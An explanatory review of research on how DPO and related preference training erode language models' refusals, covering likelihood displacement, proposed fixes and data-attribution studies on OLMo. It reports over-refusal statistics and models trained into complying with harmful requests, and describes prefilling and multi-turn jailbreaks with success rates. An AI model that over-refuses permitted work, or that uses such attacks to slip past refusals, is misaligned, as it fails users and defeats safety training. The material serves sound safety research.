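In October 2024, Razin, Malladi and colleagues at Princeton used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their paper, *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced the drop to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable while the preference loss improves. The models are now small and old, but most later work on the problem builds on this result.

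### The data and the drop in refusals

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should decline. Razin and colleagues took its 450 basic prompts, dropped 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled responses, and used 85% of the rest (about 370) for training. The model generated two responses to each prompt, so the data was on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had the same label, the reward model PairRM determined which was preferred.

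The model already refused most of these requests, so over 70% of the pairs were ties between two refusals. For example, one prompt asked for an email persuading retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Both responses declined in nearly the same words and offered other help, but PairRM marked one as better, and after DPO the model wrote the email.

Training lasted one epoch at β = 0.1 with batches of 32 pairs, or about 12 updates. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model from Google, also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8%. These figures are for the training prompts, but refusals of the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

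How PairRM ranked refusals doesn't explain the drop, because breaking ties at random gave similar results. IPO also reduced refusals, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. The learning rate may have made the drop larger. Of five rates, Razin and colleagues chose the largest that still lowered the loss by the end of training, and a lower rate would probably have reduced refusals less.

### How the loss improves while the chosen response loses probability

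Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the chosen response to −14 and the rejected one to −20. The margin grows from 0 to 6, so at β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437. But the chosen response is about 55 times less likely than before ($e^4$), and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as the same refusal worded differently. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as a harmful answer.

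Two exact strings start with very little probability, about 0.00009 combined in the example, so losing them entirely would barely change how often the model refuses. For the refusal rate to fall by 41 points, the same updates must also have lowered the probability of many other refusals.

### Why "Yes" became more likely

To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues simplified the problem to single prompts with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first trained each model on such answers with SFT, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt.

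Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", a pair with opposite meanings, did less harm. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings of "yes".

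These falls are the largest between any two training steps, and the reversals in meaning were brief. After 5 steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in the OLMo runs, but by step 25 almost all the probability was on variants of "no". Ordinary preference training may still end during a reversal, because it often shows the model each pair only once.

Researchers had previously attributed the effect to limited model capacity or conflicts between training examples. Neither can be necessary if an 8-billion-parameter model shows it when trained on just one example. SFT isn't necessary either, but without it, only Gemma-2B still shifted towards tokens with a different meaning.

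The explanation that Razin and colleagues give depends on how a model turns activations into tokens. At each position the last layer produces a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. This changes the score of every token in proportion to

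$$W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

In an invented example with two-number vectors, "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). A step of size 1 in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, so the margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 2. The subtraction removes most of what the vectors for "No" and "Never" have in common, and in this example the remainder points away from both.

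Training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's score. Displacement happens when the change in $h$ outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed in this one-token setting, the chosen token never loses probability. This counts against an earlier account by Ren and Sutherland, in which lowering the rejected response's probability shifts probability onto whatever was already likely.

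### Whole responses and the CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at all the positions matter. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h^c_k,\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_r|} h^r_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h^c_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^c_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^r_{k'}$ is the corresponding embedding for token $k'$ of the rejected response. If the chosen embeddings sum to (3, 1) and the rejected ones to (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the rejected ones sum to (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

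The score simplifies the underlying theorem, which multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and set them all to 1 as a rough simplification. To test the score, they took five subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, running from the lowest CHES scores to the highest, and trained on each subset separately. The ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement exactly, and on the lowest-scoring pairs the chosen responses gained probability. Two simpler measures of similarity failed the same test: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only the final hidden embeddings.

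CHES also depends on response length. Over 99% of the inner products between Llama's hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score by adding terms. A pair with a chosen 20-token refusal and a rejected 200-token answer could score high for that reason alone. For refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version, which divides the first term by $|y_c||y_r|$ and the second by $|y_c|^2$.

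### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high normalised scores, while pairs with one of each tended to score low. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained the original models on those alone. As alternative remedies, they tried adding an SFT term on the chosen response to the DPO loss, and replacing the data with human-labelled responses from a range of models, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal.

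| Training run | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term, all pairs | +28.6 | +20.2 | Did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −27.7 | −45.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | Did not fall |

Surprisingly, the filtered run increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though its chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. Presumably that probability went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. A developer who watched only the chosen responses' log-probabilities would have picked the wrong run.

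Five per cent of the training set is about 18 pairs, less than a single batch. Training on so little could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, and beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. The run on human-labelled pairs also used a learning rate five times lower than the others, so the better data may not be the only reason it did better. The experiment counted only refusals of unsafe prompts, so some of the gain could have come with more refusals of safe ones.

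Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses were non-refusals, which fits the "No" and "Never" analogy poorly. If probability simply moved to the opposite of the chosen response, refusals should have risen. Razin and colleagues can use the theory to predict when the chosen response will lose probability, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say in general which longer responses will gain it.

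DPO doesn't always backfire on refusal data. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests that look benign and exploit the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. DPO improved refusal in most models, although they still did poorly on the strictest of three measures.

### Training refusal and unlearning separately

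One response to the problem is to stop relying on the margin. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, object that DPO's push on a refusal fades too early, the same problem that Hybrid-DPO addresses. Their method, DOOR, has one term for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, y_r^{\le k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, s_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

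The first term uses SFT to train the model to refuse when the prompt is followed by the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. This prepares it for prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. The second term is negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model.

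The push on the refusal's log-probability has a constant strength of 1. The push on the harmful answer also starts at 1, but at β = 0.5 it falls to about 0.01 once that answer's log-probability has dropped by 10. Neither push depends on the margin. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to refusal tokens, such as "cannot", that a safety-trained model makes much more probable than the reference model does. Both versions also include ordinary SFT on harmless instructions to preserve general ability.

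Zhao and colleagues tested refusal directly. They trained on pairs of one safe and one harmful response, using prompts from SORRY-Bench and another safety dataset, then attacked the models. For Llama-3-8B the results were:

| | Original | DPO | SFT after harmful prefixes | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling attacks that succeed | 54.7% | 21.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed | 52.1% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
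| Refusal rate on XSTest | 40.9% | 45.6% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

Most of DOOR's advantage over DPO on prefilling attacks comes from its SFT half. SFT after harmful prefixes alone cuts the success rate to 7.1%, and adding the unlearning term cuts it by another 1.6 points. None of the methods helps much against multi-turn attacks, which lead the model towards a harmful request over several messages.

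XSTest is a benchmark for over-refusal, so lower is better in the last row. DPO does worst, and W-DOOR also refuses more than the original model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the random prefixes cause this. If the first few tokens of a harmful answer are innocuous, the model learns to switch to a refusal after innocuous text.

DPO displaced refusals here too, making refusal tokens less probable after a harmful prefix than they were in the original model. Yet prefilling attacks succeeded less than half as often as before, so displacement can occur alongside better safety. This fits the Princeton findings, since the preference pairs here contrasted refusals with harmful answers.

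### Bounded-DPO

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, keep the margin but limit how much the rejected response can contribute to it. Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability under the policy with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

The reference model is frozen, so the mixture can never fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the rejected response's original probability. Once it reaches that floor, the loss can only be reduced by raising the chosen response's probability. With λ = 0.5, the earlier move from (−10, −10) to (−14, −20) lowers the mixture's log-probability only to about −10.7, which is 3.3 above the chosen response's. The loss rises from 0.693 to 0.872, whereas DPO's loss fell to 0.437.

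By the same reasoning, if the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability, or half of it at λ = 0.5. But Cho and colleagues prove this only for a dataset with a single pair. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on one refusal rises, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

They also argue against using the SFT term as a remedy. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes up the probability of the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO term. In a 100-epoch run on a small part of UltraFeedback, combining DPO with the SFT term moved a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model far from its reference model, while Bounded-DPO kept it close and still raised the probability of the chosen responses.

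Bounded-DPO's benchmark gains were small. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with DPO plus an SFT term, and 72.7 with DPO. On GSM8K, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% with Bounded-DPO and 27.5% with DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, and neither benchmark tests refusal.

Other proposals change how the rejected response enters the loss or how the policy is kept near the reference model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) applies an adjustable function to the rejected response's reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a loss called SquaredPO from a different measure of distance between the two models. Its experiments cover summarisation and two general chat benchmarks, but again include no refusal test.

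### A condition for avoiding displacement

In April 2026, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, put many of these losses into one framework. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For any loss that depends only on those two log-probabilities, a training step moves the parameters along

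$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = d_c\, g_c - d_r\, g_r$$

The model and the data determine the two gradients, and the objective determines only their weights, $d_c$ and $d_r$, which Chen, Wu and colleagues call incentives. In DPO and IPO the two weights are equal. SimPO divides each weight by the length of the corresponding response. Adding an SFT term increases only $d_c$, and KTO sets each weight separately.

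For a very small step, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

$$\text{chosen: } d_c\|g_c\|^2 - d_r\langle g_c, g_r\rangle \qquad \text{rejected: } d_c\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - d_r\|g_r\|^2$$

The two gradients usually point in broadly similar directions, so their inner product is positive. Pushing the rejected response down then drags the chosen one down with it, and pushing the chosen one up lifts the rejected one. With $\rho$ as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

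$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

This range is the disentanglement band. Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8, which puts the band between 1.6 and 2.5. DPO's ratio is 1, which is below the band. With both weights at 1, the chosen log-probability falls at a rate of 0.6 and the rejected log-probability at 2.4, so the margin grows while both responses become less likely. Raising $d_c$ alone to 2 makes the chosen log-probability rise at 0.4 while the rejected one falls at 0.8. If $d_c$ is 4, the ratio is above the band and both log-probabilities rise.

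A weakness of the SFT term is that it can push $d_c/d_r$ above the band. Its weight stays fixed while DPO's own weight shrinks during training, so the ratio keeps growing. In experiments by Chen, Wu and colleagues, the ratio often reached or exceeded the band's upper edge under CPO, a reference-free loss with an SFT term.

By the formula, DPO lowers the chosen response's probability whenever $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. CHES uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients in the same comparison. Two nearly identical refusals are likely to have nearly parallel gradients, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and the band almost closes. Any choice of weights then leaves little room to lower one refusal's probability without affecting the other's, which is a good reason to remove such pairs before training. The condition covers only the two responses in one pair at one point in training,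 so it can hold for a particular refusal while updates from other pairs make the model comply more often.

Chen, Wu and colleagues turn the condition into a correction that can be added to existing losses. During training, the correction estimates the lengths of the two gradients from the model's output layer and rescales the weights so that $d_c/d_r$ stays near $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale. On Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncorrected run had evidently collapsed, since SimPO averaged 36.4 without correction. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO worked without the correction, adding it raised the average by half a point.

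Those six benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The main experiments also include AlpacaEval 2 and a run trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but they don't report refusal rates. Of the three main replies to the Princeton result, only DOOR has been tested for refusal in a comparable way.

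## Refusals lost while training for something else

The Princeton experiment was designed to strengthen refusal. Most preference training has other aims, such as more helpful answers or better mathematics, and developers hope that the refusals a model learned during SFT will survive it, but often a substantial share are lost. Three studies from 2026 each examine a different possible cause: the training objective, the text a model is trained on just before SFT, and the preference pairs.

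### Six objectives on the same task data

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning a model on ordinary task data: GSM8K, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. Training ran for 25,000 to 800,000 tokens and used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

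The objectives include SFT, DPO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. The other three build on ordinary fine-tuning:

- KL-regularised tuning adds a penalty for distance from a reference model.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token, for example one meaning "safe", in front of each prompt during both training and use.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to half of the training prompts that asks for some bad behaviour, such as faulty logic. The hope is that the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and avoid it otherwise.

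Vennemeyer and colleagues measured refusal by applying five simple jailbreaks to harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and having a classifier decide whether each attack succeeded. The attack success rate is roughly the share of requests the model did not refuse, although an attack can also fail because the model's answer is useless.

They conclude that the objective hardly matters for safety at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but matters a lot at larger budgets. There, they write, SFT and DPO make a model easier to attack as it gets better at the task, while ORPO and KL regularisation "substantially mitigate" the problem. Their averages for Llama 3.1 8B, taken over all the attacks and token budgets, support little of this:

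| Attack success rate (%, with 95% interval) | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
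| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

On GSM8K, KL-regularised tuning has the highest rate of the six objectives, and its interval lies entirely above that of SFT. Averaging over budgets could hide an advantage that appears late in training, but if vulnerability started equal across objectives and then grew more slowly under KL regularisation than under SFT, the KL average should still be lower. The growth curve in the main text covers only one of the five attacks, which may explain part of the conflict.

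On the other three datasets, the intervals of all six objectives overlap. The best and worst objectives differ by 1.6 points on engineering, 0.5 on legal reasoning and 1.2 on cybersecurity. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it "consistently" reduces vulnerability, but its average is higher than SFT's on two of the four datasets.

The remaining case is ORPO on GSM8K, whose interval just touches DPO's and overlaps with SFT's. At 800,000 tokens, 8.7% of attacks on the ORPO model succeeded, above its average of 6.8%, so its vulnerability probably grew with training as well. Attacks on the model trained with inoculation prompting succeeded only slightly more often, at 9.3%. That model solved 73.5% of the maths problems, compared with 60.0% for ORPO, so some of ORPO's apparent safety may come from having learned less.

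For DPO and ORPO, Vennemeyer and colleagues put unsafe responses among the rejected examples, so these two methods received some safety training that SFT did not. DPO still did no better than SFT on GSM8K. Comparing ORPO with DPO is fairer because both used unsafe rejected responses, and ORPO came out 2.3 points lower. But ORPO's preference term had a weight of only 0.05. By the paper's formula, it could push on the chosen response at most a twentieth as hard as the SFT term, and it's hard to see why so small an addition would change the model's behaviour much.

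The printed DPO loss also omits the reference model. It is given as $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the policy's own margin. For the earlier refusal pair, which started at $m = -8$, the initial gradient weight at β = 1 would be 0.9997, compared with 0.5 in real DPO. The formula for KL-regularised tuning subtracts the KL term from the loss, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. Both may be misprints. If the code has the same form, though, the DPO row describes a reference-free objective and the KL row describes a penalty with the wrong sign. Even with the right sign, the coefficient of 0.001 would probably have restrained the model only weakly.

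The table comparing the methods has no row for the untuned model, so it can't show how much any of them reduced refusal. The evaluations also don't test for over-refusal, so a model could have a lower attack success rate because it refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

### The last text before SFT

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, kept the objective and preference data the same and varied the text a model was trained on just before SFT. They started from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies on 500 million more tokens each, about 1% of the earlier total. Each copy got one kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic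 educational material. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

Lu and colleagues then put all six copies through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs at β = 0.1. They ran both stages with three random seeds. To measure how much refusal each model lost during DPO, separately from how much it had after SFT, they tested it on three sets of harmful requests and subtracted the refusal rate after DPO from the rate after SFT.

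Their detector counted a reply as a refusal if any of ten stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. The method is crude, but it agreed with WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 97% to 99% of replies.

| | Web-text model | Safety-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate after SFT | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Lost in DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Lost in DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 points | 6.8 points |
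| Lost in reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Lost in reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

After SFT, the two models were within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the web-text model refused about 57% of harmful requests and the safety-text model about 64%.

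Chatbot Arena is a site where users vote between two models' replies. With those votes as preference data, both models lost far less refusal than with UltraFeedback, and the safety-text model again lost about three quarters as much as the web-text one. Shorter training, rather than the human labels, could account for most of the difference between the datasets, since the Chatbot Arena run had about 160 updates and the UltraFeedback run had 469.

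Likelihood displacement can't explain the refusals lost in the two reinforcement learning tasks, because neither task uses preference pairs. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the other was to combine given numbers to reach a target. The reward depended on correct arithmetic, not on refusal. Despite a KL penalty towards the SFT model, the web-text model still lost 17 or 18 points. Both models learned each task about equally well, so the safety-text model didn't keep its refusals by learning less.

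Of the other four kinds of text, only the synthetic educational material gave partial protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but had almost no overall effect, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying refusal wording. Lu and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on the same filtered web pages and safety text, but in opposite orders. The average loss over the three benchmarks was about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first.

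They looked for a mechanism but didn't find one. DPO moved the weights of the web-text and safety-text models by nearly the same amount. Projecting onto the refusal direction did not clearly separate the two models, so a developer couldn't have used it to tell which would lose more refusals.

#### The cost in over-refusal

Some of the extra refusals were mistaken. OR-Bench tests over-refusal with one set of harmless prompts that look harmful and another of truly harmful prompts. DPO lowered the safety-text model's refusal rate by 11.3 points less than the web-text model's on the harmful set, and by 13.5 points less on the harmless set. The safety text had made refusals in general harder to remove. As measured by WildGuard, there was also at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' replies were.

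Some of the refusals that the web-text model lost during DPO were over-refusals, which developers would be glad to lose. But the trade-off between keeping refusals of harmful requests and reducing over-refusal isn't fixed. With a lower DPO learning rate, the safety-text model still kept more refusals of harmful requests, while the two models refused nearly the same share of the harmless OR-Bench prompts (51.4% and 50.4%). Both rates are still very high. The safety-text model also scored 0.9 points lower on general ability, a gap that already existed after SFT.

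#### How far a one-billion-parameter model can be trusted

The same experiment on Pythia-1B, another small open model, gave losses of 25.3 points for web text and 10.5 for safety text. So the result isn't specific to OLMo, but both models are tiny and were trained on little text by current standards. The OLMo copies scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge, which is the score expected from guessing. After DPO, their preference accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was about 50%. They had lost a large share of their refusals while learning almost nothing about which responses people or judges prefer.

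The protection also faded when Lu and colleagues started from more mature checkpoints. The safety-text model's advantage was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion, measured before they removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. Shrinking the final text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also weakened the protection, so the effect seems to depend on that text's share of total training. Nobody has tried the experiment with a final text of 40 billion tokens, which would be one per cent of 4 trillion.

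Models trained on more tokens may also lose fewer refusals. At 4 trillion tokens, the web-text model still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, averaged over the three benchmarks, compared with about 57% for the early version. Part of the large loss in the main experiment may therefore be due to undertraining.

### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

UltraFeedback and arithmetic rewards weaken refusal as a side effect, but preference data can also reward compliance directly. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found a case of this in OLMo 2 7B and edited the data to reduce it. Goodfire has a stake in the result because it sells interpretability tools. In a later post, *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company offers early access to Silico, a platform that includes methods of this kind.

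After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused many harmful requests whether or not they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, it still refused the bare requests but often complied when a formatting instruction followed. One test prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Neither model complied with the bare request, but when a word limit was added, compliance was 95% after DPO, compared with 0% after SFT. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

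Xiao and Aranguri traced the behaviour in four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** They had the model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions. They sampled 100 replies to each version from both models, and GPT-5-mini scored the replies for harm. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model, and only with the instruction, gave any harmful replies.
2. **Build a probe.** For each of these requests they ran the SFT model's refusal and the DPO model's harmful reply through the SFT model, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply. The probe is the harmful replies' average minus the refusals' average, the same kind of subtraction that gives the refusal direction.
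3. **Score the training data.** They computed the same kind of difference for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, chosen minus rejected, and compared it with the probe.
4. **Edit and retrain.** They changed the highest-scoring pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

With $\bar h(y)$ for the average activation over a response, the probe $v$ and the score of a pair are

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big[\bar h\big(y_i^{\mathrm{DPO}}\big) - \bar h\big(y_i^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{score} = \cos\big(v,\; \bar h(y_c) - \bar h(y_r)\big)$$

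The cosine is 1 if a pair pushes the model in exactly the direction of the bad behaviour, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if it pushes the opposite way. To check the probe, Xiao and Aranguri added $v$ to the SFT model's activations as it replied. The model began to comply with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but its replies to requests without one hardly changed.

In the highest-scoring pairs, which scored up to 0.59, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Ai2 built the data with a method similar to UltraFeedback's, using a pool of 20 models to write the answers and GPT-4o to grade them. Such pairs are unsurprising with this method, since a compliant answer would be chosen if the grader gave more credit for following detailed instructions than for declining.

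Goodfire calls many of these pairs mislabelled, but some are matters of taste. In one of the top five, the user requests a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. At the other end of the ranking, one chosen response is a clear over-refusal of a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The dataset taught both under-refusal and over-refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri tested the retrained models on 120 prompts with harmful requests and formatting instructions, taken from real user conversations. The table sets the harmful response rate after ordinary DPO at 100:

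| Change to the preference data | Harmful response rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 37 |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 22 |
| Remove every pair with a response from four of the 20 models | 16 |

The edits had a large effect, and removing pairs at random served as a control for the filtering. This is good evidence that the flagged pairs caused much of the behaviour. Swapping the labels on the flagged pairs worked better than deleting them, presumably because training on the swapped pairs teaches the model to refuse.

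Removing four models' responses deletes much more data than it appears to in the table. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would delete about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000, compared with 8% for the filtering. Xiao and Aranguri also tried removing sets of four models chosen by several different rankings. The figure of 16 is the best of these results and comes from a set chosen by a variant of the probe.

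Goodfire compared the probe with a language model that judged the harmfulness of each response and with a method based on training gradients. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives beat it at the smallest number they tried. Goodfire estimates that scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of making the probe, which required GPT-5-mini to score about 3.2 million replies.

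The side effects were small. Swapping labels slightly lowered GSM8K scores. Goodfire reports in the main text that filtering did not harm results on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, but notes in the appendix that filtering and swapping both slightly increased over-refusal.

A narrow behaviour may be unusually easy to trace to its training data. In the Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers used probes, language model judges and gradient methods to choose SFT data to remove from OLMo's training. For most behaviours, none of the methods beat random removal. Even after they filtered out 10% of the documents, the model was just as likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. When they deliberately mixed harmful data into benign data, the judges worked best, followed by the probes. Filtering seems to work when a limited set of examples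 teaches the behaviour, as in OLMo 2, and to fail when almost any part of the data can produce it.

### The same loss in Olmo 3

DPO still weakened refusal after Ai2 built a new preference dataset, Dolci, for the next generation of the model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a follow-up from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly trained on Dolci. DPO lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests in all four. It also lowered refusals of harmless prompts, so the models had again become more compliant in general.

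Many of the preference pairs responsible for the lost refusals used a fictional or hypothetical setting. The chosen response went along with the premise and the rejected one declined. Ai2 (2026) confirms that preference training made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Researchers with no product to sell in this area have seen the same change. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the released versions of Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests:

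| Unsafe answers (%) | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Think, AILuminate | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

Instruct answers directly, while Think reasons at length first. All four rates rose after DPO. Latif and colleagues retested the Instruct SFT model and got rates of 3.9% and 5.4%, so the Instruct increase on SORRY-Bench may be partly noise, but the increase on AILuminate is too large for that. The base model, before any SFT, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests. DPO therefore undid only a small part of SFT's improvement, a much smaller loss than in the one-billion-parameter OLMo.

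Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found a matching pattern in the Instruct model's safety-related values, which grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. The researchers predicted the changes fairly well from activations on the preference pairs alone, without training the model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74. A developer could use this method to find a safety problem in the data before paying for a training run.

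Dropping DPO to preserve refusals would also mean losing its benefits. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO on the Think preference data improved the model, whereas further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered its scores on every evaluation task.

Bhalla and colleagues instead tried to keep the gains while protecting refusal. They compared data filtering with steering the model's activations during training and with reward shaping, which corrects the loss. Reward shaping uses the activations to score how strongly each response expresses a concept, such as refusal, and adjusts the reward that a preference pair implies. For example, if the chosen response complies with a harmful request, a correction that moves the value inside DPO's sigmoid from 0 to 2 at the start of training would lower the pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12, so the model would learn less from that pair. If the chosen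 response refuses, a correction of −2 would raise the weight to 0.88.

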